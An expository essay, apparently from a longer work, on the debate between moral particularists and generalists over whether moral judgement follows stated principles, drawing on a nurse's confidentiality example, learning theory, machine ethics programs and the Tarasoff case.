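Holists reply that people already distinguish the causes of an event from the conditions it requires. Food, water and light make a plant grow. Frost would prevent growth, but its absence is not one of the causes. The larger problem with whole reasons is that they conflict with how people ordinarily explain their conduct. If someone asks the nurse why she kept quiet, she will answer that the patient told her in confidence, but on the whole-reason view this is only part of her reason. The rest includes facts she may never have considered, such as that he had not released her from her promise or tricked her into making it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the worry that such large sets of facts would seldom recur across cases, and that it would become doubtful whether people act for reasons at all.

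Crisp's version avoids the long list by using an evaluative word. The handbook could say "never betray a patient", which is short and may have no exceptions, but a new nurse would already have to know which disclosures are betrayals. Cullity observes the same pattern with enjoyment. If sadistic enjoyment is no reason to act, neither is malicious enjoyment or delight in pointless destruction, and the list grows until the only brief way to state the reason is that one would enjoy the act innocuously.

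The dispute over whether "and he has not released her" is part of the reason or a condition on it matters less to handbook writers than one might expect, because a newcomer needs to know it either way.

### Whether particularists can still speak of reasons

Another objection is that even if Dancy is right about holism, he cannot explain what he means by a reason. Berker (2007), in *Particular Reasons*, describes a three-level picture that particularists share with many of their opponents. Ordinary facts, such as that the patient spoke in confidence, determine what reasons there are and how much each weighs. Those reasons together determine whether the act is right. A simple utilitarian can write out both steps: pleasure always counts for an act, pain always counts against it, and one subtracts the total pain from the total pleasure. Particularists say that neither step has a finite formula.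 Berker calls their claim about the step from reasons to verdict noncombinatorialism, and he argues that combining it with holism leaves them with no coherent notion of a reason.

Holists have trouble explaining what it means for the confidence to be a reason for silence. They can't say it means that silence is right whenever the confidence is the only thing that matters, because the confidence might not count the same way in all those cases. Nor can they say it means that silence would be less right without the confidence, because taking one feature away may change how the others count. They can still say that the confidence "favours" silence, but Berker thinks this makes sense only if a reason always moves the total in its own direction, even if not by its exact weight. He calls a formula for combining reasons quasi-additive if it has this property. Particularists who insist that nobody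 can write the formula down seem to have no grounds for claiming that it is quasi-additive.

Lechler (2012), in *Do Particularists Have a Coherent Notion of a Reason for Action?*, replies that the formula could combine reasons differently in different cases. Suppose that, in deciding whether to tell the brother, the patient's confidence has a weight of −4 and the brother's worry a weight of +3. In some cases the weights add up, giving −1. In others, perhaps where the patient is very frightened, considerations against telling count double, giving −8 + 3 = −5. The confidence counts against telling in both kinds of case, and would do so even if no finite rule sorted cases into the two kinds.

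Berker anticipated this reply and constructed a patchwork in which a favourable reason can defeat the case for an act, even though each part looks harmless. It adds two weights, r₁ + r₂, but subtracts 500 whenever r₁ is exactly 10. If r₂ is 0, an r₁ of 9 gives a total of 9, but an r₁ of 10 gives −490. Lechler answers that only some patchworks have this defect, and that doubling unfavourable weights does not produce it. She adds that particularists need not know the whole formula. They have some ground for confidence if, in every case they have considered, favourable reasons have strengthened the case for the act and unfavourable reasons have weakened it.

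Dancy made his own position harder to defend by denying that reasons on the same side always add up. He wrote that two such reasons may turn on each other like rats. Lechler illustrates the point with some friends choosing between two bars. One has live music, which they would like, but the musicians are bad. The friends then learn that the band plays folk. They dislike folk, but they find bad playing easier to bear in folk music, so on balance the bar becomes more attractive. The folk music is a reason against going, but it also weakens another, the bad playing. Considered only as a reason, it still counts the way Berker requires.

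This clears particularists of incoherence but somewhat weakens their position. If they rely on how reasons have behaved so far, they are trusting a general pattern, which they usually tell generalists not to do. Berker suggests that they might do better to state particularism without the notions of reasons and weights, and *Particularism and Holism*, a doctoral dissertation, proposes giving up contributory reasons altogether.

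### A rule that allows for variation

Even if reasons vary as Dancy says, step 4 of his argument is open to challenge. Väyrynen and the philosophers Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge point out that a principle can mention the circumstances that make a reason vary. Their favourite precedent is Kant, whose theory, on one reading, combines holism with a supreme principle. On that reading, the fact that an act would make someone happy counts in its favour when the happiness and the way of getting it are consistent with the categorical imperative, and counts for nothing otherwise.

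The nurses could write a principle of this sort:

> If a patient tells a nurse something private about himself in confidence, that is a reason for her not to repeat it, unless (a) he has released her, (b) the listener is a colleague who needs the information for his care, or (c) he asked for secrecy to hide harm he is doing to someone. The reason is stronger the more he stands to lose if the information gets out, and weaker the more people already know it.

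The words "private about himself" state an enabler, clauses (a) to (c) state disablers, and the last sentence covers an intensifier and an attenuator. The principle is contributory, so a threat to the neighbour can still outweigh the reason the principle describes. That reason varies with context, as holism allows, and the whole principle is short enough to write on a card.

Richard Holton, in his symposium with Cullity, gives the example of a compost heap. Adding alkaline material is good for a heap that is too acid and bad for one that already has too much lime. The amount added also matters, because the worms need food but too much at once can kill them. What is good for the heap therefore depends on context, but a gardener can work out the conditions worms like and derive a finite set of rules. Holton, who is himself a kind of particularist, concludes that holism is not enough to establish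 particularism, which also needs the premise that there is no end to the considerations that can matter.

That premise is plausible but unproven. A critic of the nurses' card can ask about a patient who confided while delirious, or one who has since died. Each question may require another clause, but the list of clauses may still be finite. McKeever and Ridge argue that it must be, because otherwise nobody could learn to judge new cases reliably. Particularists have replies to this argument.

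### Cosmic accidents

Dancy accepts that holism and principles are logically compatible, but he now argues that if holism is true, nothing requires reasons to fall into a pattern that a set of principles could capture. If they did, it would be "a sort of cosmic accident". He adds that people who learned that no such set existed could go on making moral judgements exactly as before. He challenges generalists to show that moral thought needs principles.

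McKeever and Ridge reply that whether a principle is true by accident depends on what goodness is, which holism does not settle. Suppose that being good is the same thing as being a pleasure without malice. Then "pleasure is good unless it is malicious" describes a reason that varies with context, yet the principle is no more accidental than the identity it follows from. The example shows that a holist principle need not be accidental, but it gives no reason to believe that goodness is pleasure without malice.

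Väyrynen's reply depends less on a particular theory. He argues that something must explain why any moral reason is a reason, and that the same explanation usually accounts for the exceptions. In his example, Mark manipulates Hannah into promising never to speak ill of him, no matter how he treats her. If promises matter because they sustain a useful practice, Hannah may have no reason to keep this one, because keeping it would reward Mark for abusing the practice. The same may be true if promises matter because people should meet the expectations they create, since Mark has no claim to have this expectation met.

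The nurses could explain their card in the same way. Suppose confidences matter because patients should control who knows their private affairs. A patient who lets the nurse tell his brother is exercising that control. When he enters treatment, he normally expects those treating him to know what they need to know. And his control over his own affairs does not entitle him to hide what he does to others. Clauses (a) to (c) therefore have a common source.

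Dancy can accept that every reason has an explanation and still deny that the explanation carries over to other cases. Keeping a confidence might matter in one case because of the patient's control over his affairs, in another because patients who hear of gossip stop coming, and in a third because of an old friendship. Väyrynen answers that there may be several true principles about confidences, one for each concern, or that one concern may make confidences count while the others only strengthen the reason. He admits he can't prove that every moral reason fits his account. His reply therefore defeats the charge of accident wherever there is a common explanation, but whether there is one must be shown separately for each kind of reason. Generalists can also ask particularists for an explanation. *Holism, Weight, and Undercutting* (2010) objects that particularists emphasise holism but have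 not been able to explain it, and proposes to derive it from a few simple assumptions.

### Hedges and what they leave to the reader

Nobody knows whether a list of exceptions is complete, so several philosophers prefer hedged principles, which hold by default or under normal conditions and do not list their exceptions. The simplest hedge is "unless something prevents it". Väyrynen objects that this gives no idea of what could prevent it or why. The more careful hedges also rely on knowledge the reader must already have, though each relies on different knowledge.

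Holton starts from a problem about logic. In a deductively valid argument, adding premises never makes the conclusion stop following. If "this repeats a confidence" and "you should not repeat confidences" together entail that the nurse should keep silent, they still entail it when we add that the neighbour's life is at risk. Holton saves the deduction by adding a premise that he calls "That's it", and by building the same condition into the principle:

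- This act repeats a confidence.
- (x)((x repeats a confidence & That's it) → you should not do x).
- That's it.
- So you should not do this.

"That's it" means that no further true principle and facts supersede those in the argument. They would supersede them by yielding an incompatible verdict from a fuller description of the act. If silence puts the neighbour in danger, "That's it" is false. The argument is still valid but no longer establishes its conclusion, though the principle in it can still be true.

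A technical difficulty is that adding an irrelevant fact, such as that grass is green, to a true principle seems to produce a fuller argument that supersedes a rival. Holton therefore requires that a genuine moral principle contain no unnecessary clauses, though he concedes that he has not worked out the details. He also says that such principles are better for justifying a verdict than for finding one. To apply "keep what you are told in confidence" with this hedge, the new nurse has to know that nothing else about the case matters, which requires a good grasp of everything else in morality that might matter.

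Mark Lance and Margaret Little's account requires a different kind of knowledge. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they read "lying is wrong" as "lying is wrong under privileged conditions", where privileged conditions are roughly the normal ones. Those conditions don't hold when a murderer asks where his intended victim is hiding, or in a card game where bluffing is part of the fun. In the card game, the rule against lying has lost its point rather than been overridden by something more important. Similarly, a patient might tell the nurse a dreadful secret while rehearsing his part in a play. To recognize that he isn't confiding in her, she has to know what confiding normally is and what it is for, and the handbook's sentence describes neither.

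Ravi Thakral argues that moral principles are generics, sentences about a kind of thing that can be true despite exceptions. "Mosquitoes have wings" and "mosquitoes carry West Nile virus" are both generics, but the second is true even though most mosquitoes don't carry the virus. "In chess, bishops move diagonally" allows no exceptions. Thakral thinks moral principles vary in the same way. "Stealing is wrong" may have many more exceptions than "pleasure is good", while "torturing babies just for fun is wrong" may have none, like the rule about bishops. Readers can't tell from a generic's grammar how common its exceptions are. Someone who knew nothing about mosquitoes could not learn from the two sentences that wings are common and infection is rare, and a newcomer who reads "nurses keep confidences" could not learn from it whether exceptions are common or almost unheard of.

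Väyrynen includes the explanation of a reason in the principle. An act that keeps a confidence is right in that respect, provided that it stands in what he calls the designated relation. This is whatever relation makes confidences matter, such as respecting a patient's control over his private affairs, and people with different moral theories can specify it differently. A nurse who understands the relation can recognise an exception that a list of exceptions has left out.

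But two clinics could print the same rule for different reasons. Suppose the nurse could tell a stranger abroad about the conviction with no chance of anyone finding out. If confidences matter because patients must control who knows their affairs, she still has a reason to keep quiet. She may have none if they matter only because gossip drives patients away, since this disclosure would do no harm. So the reader has to know the purpose of the rule, which the nurses could print beside it.

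John Horty's approach changes the logic and leaves the principle short. A default is a rule that licenses a conclusion unless something blocks it, so new information can force one to withdraw a conclusion, which cannot happen in ordinary deduction. Let the nurses have three defaults:

- D1: if a patient told you something in confidence, keep silent.
- D2: if silence leaves someone in danger, do not keep silent. D2 ranks above D1.
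- D3: if the patient has released you, set D1 aside.

If the nurse knows only that the patient told her in confidence, D1 applies, nothing blocks it, and she concludes that she should keep silent. If she also knows that silence leaves the neighbour in danger, D1 and D2 both apply but support conflicting conclusions. D2 ranks higher, so she concludes that she should speak. D1 still applies, so the confidence remains a reason for silence, although it is outweighed. If instead there is no danger and a telephone call has released her from the confidence, D3 removes D1 from consideration. The confidence is then no longer a reason for silence, and she can draw no conclusion from D1 either way. The logic therefore distinguishes outweighing a reason from disabling it, a distinction that holists accuse their opponents of overlooking. Horty has applied similar methods to legal precedent.

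The handbook's seven words correspond to D1 alone. To reason as the nurses do, a newcomer also needs D2, D3 and the ranking, all of which the nurses could print for her. The discussion of Holton's compost heap left open whether such a list would ever be complete. Even a complete list would not settle whether the patient released her by shrugging and looking out of the window when she asked if she could mention it to his brother.

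## Whether moral judgement can be learned from examples without a stated rule

An older nurse could teach a newcomer to tell when a patient's shrug gives her permission to repeat something told in confidence, without adding anything to the handbook. On rounds, she would point out that one patient's shrug meant yes and another's meant "leave me alone". After some weeks, the newcomer would be judging kinds of shrugs she had never seen before. She might by then have learned a rule that nobody has put into words, or something that is not a rule at all.

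### Virtue as a way of seeing

In *Virtue and Reason*, McDowell (1979) argues that good judgement does not depend on a rule, worded or unworded. In his main example, a kind person acts kindly because the situation requires it, so she must be able to tell when it does. McDowell calls this ability a sensitivity and compares it to perception. Sparing one person's feelings can be a mistake when someone else has a right that matters more, so a kind person must notice rights too, and whatever else might matter. McDowell concludes that the virtues are aspects of a single complex sensitivity rather than separate skills, and that this sensitivity is what people try to instil when they teach a moral outlook. If so, a clinic can't teach discretion alone, because a nurse who kept quiet while a patient's neighbour was in danger would not be discreet in McDowell's sense.

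In McDowell's account, a virtuous person sees one fact about a situation as the one that matters. Suppose a man misses a pleasant party to comfort a friend in trouble. The friend's trouble and the man's concern for his friends explain what he did, but they would explain it equally well if he had thought he ought to be elsewhere. To understand the act as virtuous, we also have to see why the friend's trouble stood out for him among all the facts about that evening. McDowell adds that the competing considerations are then silent. When a brave person faces danger for a cause, the danger gives him no reason to run away in that situation, so he does not weigh it against the cause. Under contributory principles, by contrast, a reason that is outweighed still counts for something.

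McDowell denies that there is a fixed ranking of concerns that would let someone write down which fact should stand out. He holds that virtue is uncodifiable. However carefully people drew up a code of conduct, he says, they would meet cases in which applying it mechanically seemed wrong, and not always because they had changed their minds. He cites Aristotle in support, and says the thesis should be obvious to anyone free of the prejudice that acting consistently requires following a rule that could be stated. Most of the paper attacks this prejudice.

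The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out a difficulty with comparing moral judgement to perception. A nurse deciding whether to speak to the brother can't perceive the disclosure, because it hasn't happened. She has to know that it would be wrong, and people also know such things about purely imaginary cases. Her knowledge therefore looks more like an a priori grasp of which facts are reasons for what than like seeing. Dancy accepts this, although it commits him to a priori knowledge of something that could have been otherwise.

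### Going on in the same way

McDowell takes his argument about consistency from Wittgenstein. A teacher tells a pupil to keep adding 2, and the pupil writes 2, 4, 6, 8 and so on up to 1000, then continues with 1004 and 1008. His numbers up to 1000 fit "add 2", but they also fit a rule on which the steps get larger after 1000. The evidence of what someone understands is always a finite stretch of behaviour, which fits more than one continuation. It therefore does not establish that someone who understands the instruction has a mechanism in his mind that produces the right numbers, as people like to think. Asking the pupil does not help, because he could sincerely say "I'm adding 2 each time" just before writing 1004.

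McDowell thinks teachers are right to expect 1002 from their pupils, but he questions the idea that a hidden mechanism justifies their confidence. He thinks it rests on what people share, and he quotes the philosopher Stanley Cavell's list, which includes a sense of humour and a sense of what is outrageous, what is similar to what, and what counts as a rebuke or as forgiveness. Cavell says that nothing else ensures that people will carry a word into new contexts in the same way. McDowell says that this thought makes people dizzy, and that they comfort themselves by imagining that rules keep them on rails.

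McDowell then applies this to disagreements in which the arguments run out. One nurse thinks the shrug was a release, another disagrees, and each ends up saying "Don't you see?" McDowell denies that a nurse in this position must either know a rule she can't yet put into words or simply be deciding what to say. Even arithmetic relies on a shared sense of what is similar, so relying on it can't disqualify a judgement about a shrug. Rather than repeat herself, the nurse can describe the case in a new way or explain what confidences are for, which may persuade her colleague without proving anything.

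Pupils see a few examples, hear some talk about them, and then handle new cases without help. McDowell thinks instruction changes which situations strike them as alike. He argues that their achievement is harder to understand if we say they have worked out a universal formula, because they would have to guess, from very little, a formula that their teachers can't state. Anyone who writes down what the pupils have learned will produce rough generalizations and some examples followed by "and so on", which help only a reader who has already caught on. On this view, such a handbook can be useful to a newcomer with the right upbringing but nearly useless to anyone else.

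The argument from Wittgenstein answers an objection to the view that virtue can't be codified, but it can't show that the view is true, since it applies equally to adding 2, which has a rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that particularism of this kind would be true wherever people use concepts. It would pose little problem for Kantians if it left the categorical imperative as secure as the elementary laws of logic. We also can't infer from the ease of expert judgement that no rule underlies it. As McKeever and Ridge observe, people can just "see" that a sentence is ungrammatical, although grammar has rules.

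### Whether evaluative words have a shape

McDowell has a separate argument that begins with words such as "cruel" and "treacherous". Philosophers call the concepts behind these words thick, because each seems both to describe an act and to evaluate it. Non-cognitivists, who think that moral judgements express attitudes rather than beliefs about facts, want to separate the description from the evaluation. They hold that "treacherous" picks out a class of acts in neutral terms and adds disapproval. Croom explains in *Thick Concepts, Non-Cognitivism, and Wittgenstein's Rule-Following Considerations* that, on this view, thick concepts have a descriptive shape, so people can master them without sharing the evaluation. For example, an anthropologist with no feelings about secrets could study which disclosures the nurses call betrayals and predict what they would say about the next one.

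McDowell uses the arguments about rule-following to deny that acts falling under a moral concept must share a feature that can be stated in neutral terms. The acts that the nurses call betrayals may belong together only from the point of view of someone who understands why betrayal matters. Philosophers usually call this the shapelessness of the evaluative with respect to the descriptive.

This claim has a weak and a strong version, and McDowell's opponents can accept the weak one, which is that the meaning of "betrayal" does not specify a descriptive pattern that all betrayals fit. The meaning of "water" did not specify a chemical formula either, but chemists found one, and somebody who knew every act of betrayal might likewise discover what unites them. The strong version is that no such pattern exists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that only the strong version would rule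 out descriptive principles, and that nobody could establish it just by thinking about words. The strong version also has large consequences, since according to Roberts (2011), in *Shapelessness and the Thick*, philosophers who hold that thick concepts can't be divided must accept shapelessness, and with it a radical holism and particularism.

Väyrynen questions whether the evaluation is part of the meaning. People who call a film "lewd" rather than "sexually explicit" usually disapprove of it, so listeners infer disapproval from the choice of word. If "treacherous" works like this, the anthropologist could learn its meaning from descriptions alone, and shapelessness would lose its main support. Her success at predicting the nurses' verdicts would be weaker evidence against shapelessness, however, because McDowell allows that people can appreciate from the inside a way of thinking they do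 not share if it is close enough to their own. The nurses' way of thinking may be close enough to hers, since she has presumably had secrets too.

### The argument that there must be a pattern

Jackson, Pettit and Smith argue that right acts have something in common, because people who learn the word "right" from finitely many acts can apply it to new ones. In *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000), they start with how a verdict changes as information comes in. We hear that someone broke a promise and think the act wrong. We then learn that breaking it was necessary to save a life, and we decide it was right. Later we learn that many more people died as a result, and we return to our first verdict. All the information that changes our verdict is descriptive. Without a pattern connecting descriptions to verdicts, it is hard to see what would guide a learner's response to a different story.

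Dancy answered that learners might rely on resemblance to a prototype. A follower of McDowell could say instead that there is a pattern but that only evaluative words express it. On this view, the learner follows the story by tracking whether the promise-breaker let people down. But the story gives her only descriptive facts, so she must reliably get from those facts to the judgement that he let people down. That still looks like a connection between descriptions and verdicts, even if it is too complicated for anyone to state.

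Schroeder (2007), in *A Matter of Principle*, thinks that Dancy objects less to patterns than to a particular way of explaining them. He agrees that holism is compatible with exceptionless generalizations. On Schroeder's reading, Dancy wants to reject the assumption that every reason derives from something that is a reason in itself, whatever the circumstances.

Schroeder draws a comparison with a theory on which every wrong act is wrong because God has forbidden it. Its defenders can't add that disobeying God is wrong in itself, because then at least one act would be wrong for some other reason. So their theory covers every wrong act without implying that any act is wrong in itself. Jackson, Pettit and Smith could prove that there is a pattern without refuting Dancy's central claim, if Schroeder is right.

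### Practical wisdom and the checklist

McKeever and Ridge (2006), in *Principled Ethics*, defend generalism as a regulative ideal. One of their arguments is that people could not know which particular acts are right unless there were principles. Leibowitz (2009), in *A Defense of a Particularist Research Program*, reconstructs it. Suppose a nurse knows that it was right to warn the neighbour. Her powers of perception are limited, so the reasons she recognized must be limited in number, and at least in principle she could list them. Call the whole list RC. The following principle then has no exceptions:

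> Any act is right if RC is true of it, nothing in the situation explains why RC would not be a reason for it, and no other moral reasons are present.

The middle condition allows for holism. Leibowitz objects that a principle like this adds little to supervenience, which particularists already accept. It also wouldn't help a newcomer any more than the hedge "unless something prevents it" would.

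McKeever and Ridge argue from practical wisdom that moral principles can be stated without gaps. They define practical wisdom as the ability to gain moral knowledge in a wide range of situations, including strange ones. The best explanation of this ability, they say, is that a wise person already knows, and can articulate, every kind of consideration that might be relevant. *Explaining Moral Knowledge* (Leibowitz, 2014) describes the result as a mental checklist. The wise person looks for possible reasons, then for facts that enable or disable them, then for whatever strengthens or weakens the reasons that remain, and finally applies a principle that balances them. McKeever and Ridge imagine Wanda, a wise woman who visits an alien culture. Once she has the non-moral facts, she can judge what people do there, because her list already covers whatever might matter. If they are right, someone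 like Wanda could state the whole list for others to write down.

Leibowitz points out that most people know that some acts are wrong without having a list of everything that could make an act wrong. If they know this in some other way, wise people may just be better at knowing in that way. If the list is the only way to know, a child who has learned half of it knows nothing, and it is hard to see how anyone grows wiser by degrees. He draws a parallel with danger, since people can know that an act is dangerous without first listing everything that could make an act dangerous.

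Leibowitz prefers to think of moral judgement as a skill, like riding a motorcycle off-road. A good rider can manage ground that differs somewhat from the ground she trained on. On very strange ground she will learn faster than a beginner, but she will still need practice. The same may be true of Wanda's moral judgement. If a supercomputer gave her the position of every particle in the alien world, she would have all the non-moral facts, yet she might still have no idea which acts there were wrong. Leibowitz also imagines Wendy, who judges as reliably as Wanda at home and in similar places, and can justify her judgements just as well. In a radically alien culture, however, Wendy can form no moral judgement at all. Leibowitz sees no reason to deny that she is wise, and a particularist who can explain her wisdom may have explained enough.

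According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Schroeder likewise thinks that McKeever and Ridge exaggerate how far wisdom reaches, and he adds that people regularly gain knowledge in other fields without principles. The encyclopedia offers generalists a partial answer. People who reason well grasp that "if p then q" and "p" together yield "q", but they don't add this rule as a premise each time they draw a conclusion. Wanda might grasp her moral principles in the same implicit way. This answer makes the checklist more believable as a description of how she thinks, but it drops the claim that she can state what is on the list, which the newcomer needed her to do.

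### How much pattern a learner needs

Learning theory, the mathematical study of what can be learned from examples, can make the dispute more precise. The illustration below is invented, and none of the philosophers discussed here relies on it.

Each case at the clinic can be described by ten yes-or-no features, such as whether the patient asked for secrecy, whether he has released the nurse from it, and whether anyone is in danger. This gives 2¹⁰ = 1,024 kinds of case. A teacher labels some of them "tell" or "keep silent", and the newcomer has to label the rest. If any assignment of verdicts to the 1,024 kinds might be correct, and she considers all assignments equally likely, she can learn nothing from the examples about a kind she hasn't seen. Even after she has seen 1,023 kinds, exactly two assignments fit the labels, and they disagree about the last kind.

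Now suppose, as a simple atomist does, that every feature has a fixed weight and that the nurse should keep silent when the total passes some threshold. Learning theorists measure the flexibility of such a family of rules by its Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, which is the size of the largest set of cases to which rules in the family can assign verdicts in every possible combination. For rules that weigh ten features against a threshold, it is 11. These rules can produce all 2,048 combinations of verdicts on some sets of 11 cases, but not on any set of 12. The number of examples a learner needs for a given accuracy and degree of confidence grows roughly in proportion to the VC dimension.

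A weighted rule can represent holism if pairs of features have weights of their own. Suppose the patient's request for secrecy has a weight of 3 in favour of silence, and the pair "asked for secrecy and has since released her" has a weight of −3. The request then counts 3 without a release and 3 − 3 = 0 with one, so the release is a disabler. If a ward manager asks for secrecy to hide his thefts, a pair weight of −6 turns 3 into −3, and the request becomes a reason against silence. Ten features form 45 pairs, so a rule with pair weights has ten single weights, 45 pair weights and a threshold, and the family of such rules has a VC dimension of 56.

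Some cases require larger combinations of features. If the brother bullied the patient into releasing the nurse, the release may not disable anything, so the rule needs a weight for three features together.

| Largest combination of features that has its own weight | VC dimension with ten features |
|---|---|
| One | 11 |
| Two | 56 |
| Three | 176 |
| Ten | 1,024 |

So holism comes in degrees, and a limited holism is learnable. Limiting it helps more as the number of features grows. Thirty features give over a billion kinds of case, but the VC dimension of the rules with pair weights is only 466. Stenseke (2023), in *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, makes a related calculation for a salad bar with 30 ingredients. Sun-dried tomatoes and pineapple may be delicious separately and horrible together, so a diner who wants the best possible salad has to consider every combination, which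 takes about 34 years at one salad a second. Stenseke is concerned with the time needed to compute an answer, which is a separate obstacle because a learner may have enough examples to determine a good rule and still be unable to find it in a reasonable time.

The calculation partly supports Jackson, Pettit and Smith, because learners can't generalise beyond their examples unless something limits the patterns they consider and the true pattern is at least roughly among them. But McDowell's shared sense of similarity could provide that limit. The pupil who wrote 1004 had seen the same numbers as everyone else but found a different continuation natural. A learnable pattern also doesn't have to fit in a sentence. The nurses could print all 56 numbers, but a newcomer could hardly think with them, and she wouldn't learn from them why a thief's request for secrecy counts for less than a patient's.

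The illustration makes two assumptions that favour the generalist. The first is that the newcomer already knows whether each feature is present. But her original difficulty was deciding whether a shrug is a release, and McDowell would say that noticing such things is most of what she has to learn. The second is that later cases come from the same mixture as the examples. The mathematical guarantee holds only if they do, and even then it allows some mistakes. It therefore suits Wendy, who is reliable at home, much better than Wanda. Combinations that were rare or absent at the clinic may be common in an alien culture, where a rule that was nearly perfect at home could fail repeatedly.

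### Programs that learn from cases

A computer program can be a stricter test of shapelessness than the anthropologist, because it can be built without any experience of keeping secrets. For decades, people have been building programs that make ethical decisions. In *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020) found 49 papers describing 48 of them. They used an older distinction between top-down systems, whose builders write an ethical theory into them, and bottom-up systems, which learn from data, with hybrids in between. This resembles the difference between giving the newcomer a handbook and taking her on the rounds.

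Dancy suggested that neural networks might show how people can classify situations without principles. A neural network is a program that learns by adjusting the strengths of connections between many simple units, without anyone writing a rule for it to follow. Guarini (2010), in *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition*, tried out the suggestion with simple recurrent networks, which take in input one piece at a time and keep a trace of earlier pieces. The networks classified moral cases, but Guarini used them to raise doubts about Dancy's suggestion.

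A network may work with principles even if no rule has been written down. According to Guarini, someone can tacitly take a contributory principle into account by using the information it contains without formulating it. He suggests there would be some reason to believe in a contributory principle about killing if the fact that an act kills a person helped to explain which cases people find similar, regardless of whether the victim was guilty or the killing permissible. The victim's innocence could then be an intensifier. Guarini uses intensifiers to defend some contributory principles, although Dancy introduced them partly to undermine such principles.

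Guarini also argues that particularists have trouble explaining degrees of similarity. A nurse may find that a careless remark to a patient's brother is more like a diagnosis let slip at dinner than like a warning to a neighbour. But Guarini points out that any two cases have infinitely many similarities. For example, the person in each is not identical to one fish, to two fish, and so on. Comparisons are useful only if something picks out the respects that matter, and he regards contributory principles as attempts to name those respects. Beauchamp objected to casuistry on similar grounds. A particularist can answer that a respect may matter in one comparison and not in the next, but then has to explain how the nurses' earlier comparisons could have taught them anything about later ones.

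Guarini does not expect a complete moral principle to be surveyable, meaning short and simple enough for people to reason with consciously. He suspects that a principle the length of a single encyclopaedia volume would already be too long, and a complete one might be at least that long. For example, what people may promise depends on their relationships. Habib may promise to take Jasmine to a parade because he is her father, but a stranger may not make the same promise without asking her parents. Countless other relationships matter too, and Guarini sees no obvious way to cover them all briefly in non-moral terms.

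A machine might be able to use a moral principle that is too long for people. The operating system Debian 4.0 has over 200 million lines of code, which by his estimate would fill about 1,000 volumes, and computers run it without difficulty. He also cites a learning program by Michael Anderson, Susan Leigh Anderson and Chris Armen that produced a principle short enough for people to take in, though only for a very limited part of biomedical ethics. Examples can therefore lead to a rule that people can read, at least where few considerations are relevant.

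Early programs like these are weak evidence about human judgement. Their designers chose the cases and the terms used to describe them, and so did much of the noticing that McDowell cares about before the programs ran. Stenseke complained in 2023 that machine ethics had no common benchmarks and that researchers tested each system only under its own experimental conditions, which made it hard to know how far any result generalised.

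Language models learn from ordinary text, so nobody has to reduce each case to a short list of features. But agreement with people about familiar cases would not show that a model responds to the features that matter, because it might have learned only that certain words usually go with certain verdicts. A better test would use the story of the broken promise. The tester adds the life saved and then the many lives lost, and checks that the verdict changes each time. She also changes the promise-breaker's name and the day of the week, and checks that the verdict stays the same. A model that had merely learned to associate "broke a promise" with "wrong" would give the right verdict at the beginning and end of the story but the wrong one in the middle, where breaking the promise saves a life.

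## Applying a principle to a new case

The nurses' story of a patient who threatens his neighbour resembles a real case. In August 1969, Prosenjit Poddar, an outpatient at the University of California's hospital in Berkeley, told his psychologist, Lawrence Moore, that he was going to kill a young woman when she came home from a summer in Brazil. He did not name her, but she was easily identifiable as Tatiana Tarasoff. Moore and two colleagues decided that Poddar should be committed for observation, and Moore wrote to the campus police for help. The officers detained Poddar, thought him rational, and released him when he promised to stay away from her. Moore's superior, Harvey Powelson, then asked the police to return Moore's letter, told staff to destroy the copies and Moore's notes, and ordered them not to have Poddar confined. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her parents. Poddar persuaded her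 brother to share a flat with him near her home, and he killed her on 27 October, shortly after she returned.

These are the facts as her parents alleged them, since the case went to appeal before any trial. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of University of California* (1976), the Supreme Court of California allowed the parents to amend their complaint and sue the therapists. Four of the seven justices held that if a therapist determines, or by the standards of his profession should determine, that a patient presents a serious danger of violence to someone, he must use reasonable care to protect the intended victim. Depending on the case, he may have to warn the victim, call the police or take other steps. The court also held that the therapists were immune from liability for failing to confine Poddar, and that the police had owed Tarasoff no duty to warn her. Justice Mosk agreed with the result on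 narrower grounds. Justice Clark dissented, joined by Justice McComb.

The justices were deciding who could be sued in California, not what Moore morally ought to have done, but they argued over the same conflict he faced. His profession had long ago deliberated about confidences and written down a rule. He could try to apply that rule as it stood or reopen the question of what confidentiality requires.

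### Deduction from a rule

The simplest way to apply a rule is to deduce a verdict from it. The German legal philosopher Robert Alexy (2003), in *Balancing and Subsumption*, gives the general form of such an argument. A short version for Moore's case would be:

1. (x)(Tx → ORx): anyone who has learned something in confidence (T) ought (O) to keep silent about it (R).
2. (x)(Sx → Tx): a therapist whose patient tells him something during treatment (S) has learned it in confidence.
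3. Sa: Poddar told Moore of his plan during treatment.
4. ORa: so Moore ought to keep silent about it.

Premises like the second connect the words of the rule with the facts, and a difficult case may need a long chain of them. People can disagree about any premise in the chain, but once they accept them all, they have nothing left to deliberate. Someone who had only the text of the rule could reach the conclusion as easily as the people who wrote the rule.

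A second deduction is just as good. Anyone who knows that a person is in serious danger ought to warn that person, and Moore knew that Tarasoff was. He can't use logic to decide which of the two rules to give up.

The medical profession had partly foreseen the problem. The American Medical Association's ethical principles of 1957, which the court quoted, forbade a physician to reveal a confidence unless the law required it or it became necessary to protect the welfare of the individual or the community. With that exception, the first deduction fails whenever disclosure is necessary. But the exception only permits disclosure, so a physician who stayed silent would not have broken the rule. The court instead based the duty to protect Tarasoff on the special relationship between therapist and patient. Somebody also has to decide whether disclosure is "necessary", and people who know the rule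 can still disagree about that. Moore thought Poddar should be in hospital, the officers thought him rational, and Powelson wanted no further action.

### Balancing

W. D. Ross would have said that Moore had two real duties and had to judge which was weightier in his situation. Ross offered no formula for this. The Supreme Court of California also described its reasoning as weighing effective treatment and patients' privacy against the public's safety from violent assault. It thought the harm a warning would do to the patient was uncertain, whereas the victim might lose her life. It therefore concluded that confidentiality had to yield, but only as far as disclosure was essential to avert the danger.

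On Ross's view, an outweighed duty still has some force. Beauchamp and Childress, whose textbook also relies on balancing, set conditions for overriding a norm, including a realistic prospect of achieving the aim, no morally better alternative, and no greater infringement than the aim requires. The court in Tarasoff similarly told therapists to disclose discreetly and to preserve as much of the patient's privacy as they could. A telephone call to Tarasoff's parents might meet these conditions, but a notice in the student newspaper would not.

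Alexy has tried to make weighing as orderly as deduction. In his view, as Alexy, in *On the Structure of Legal Principles*, explains, legal principles are commands to optimize, which tell people to realize something as far as possible. When two principles conflict, he compares them with what he calls the Weight Formula:

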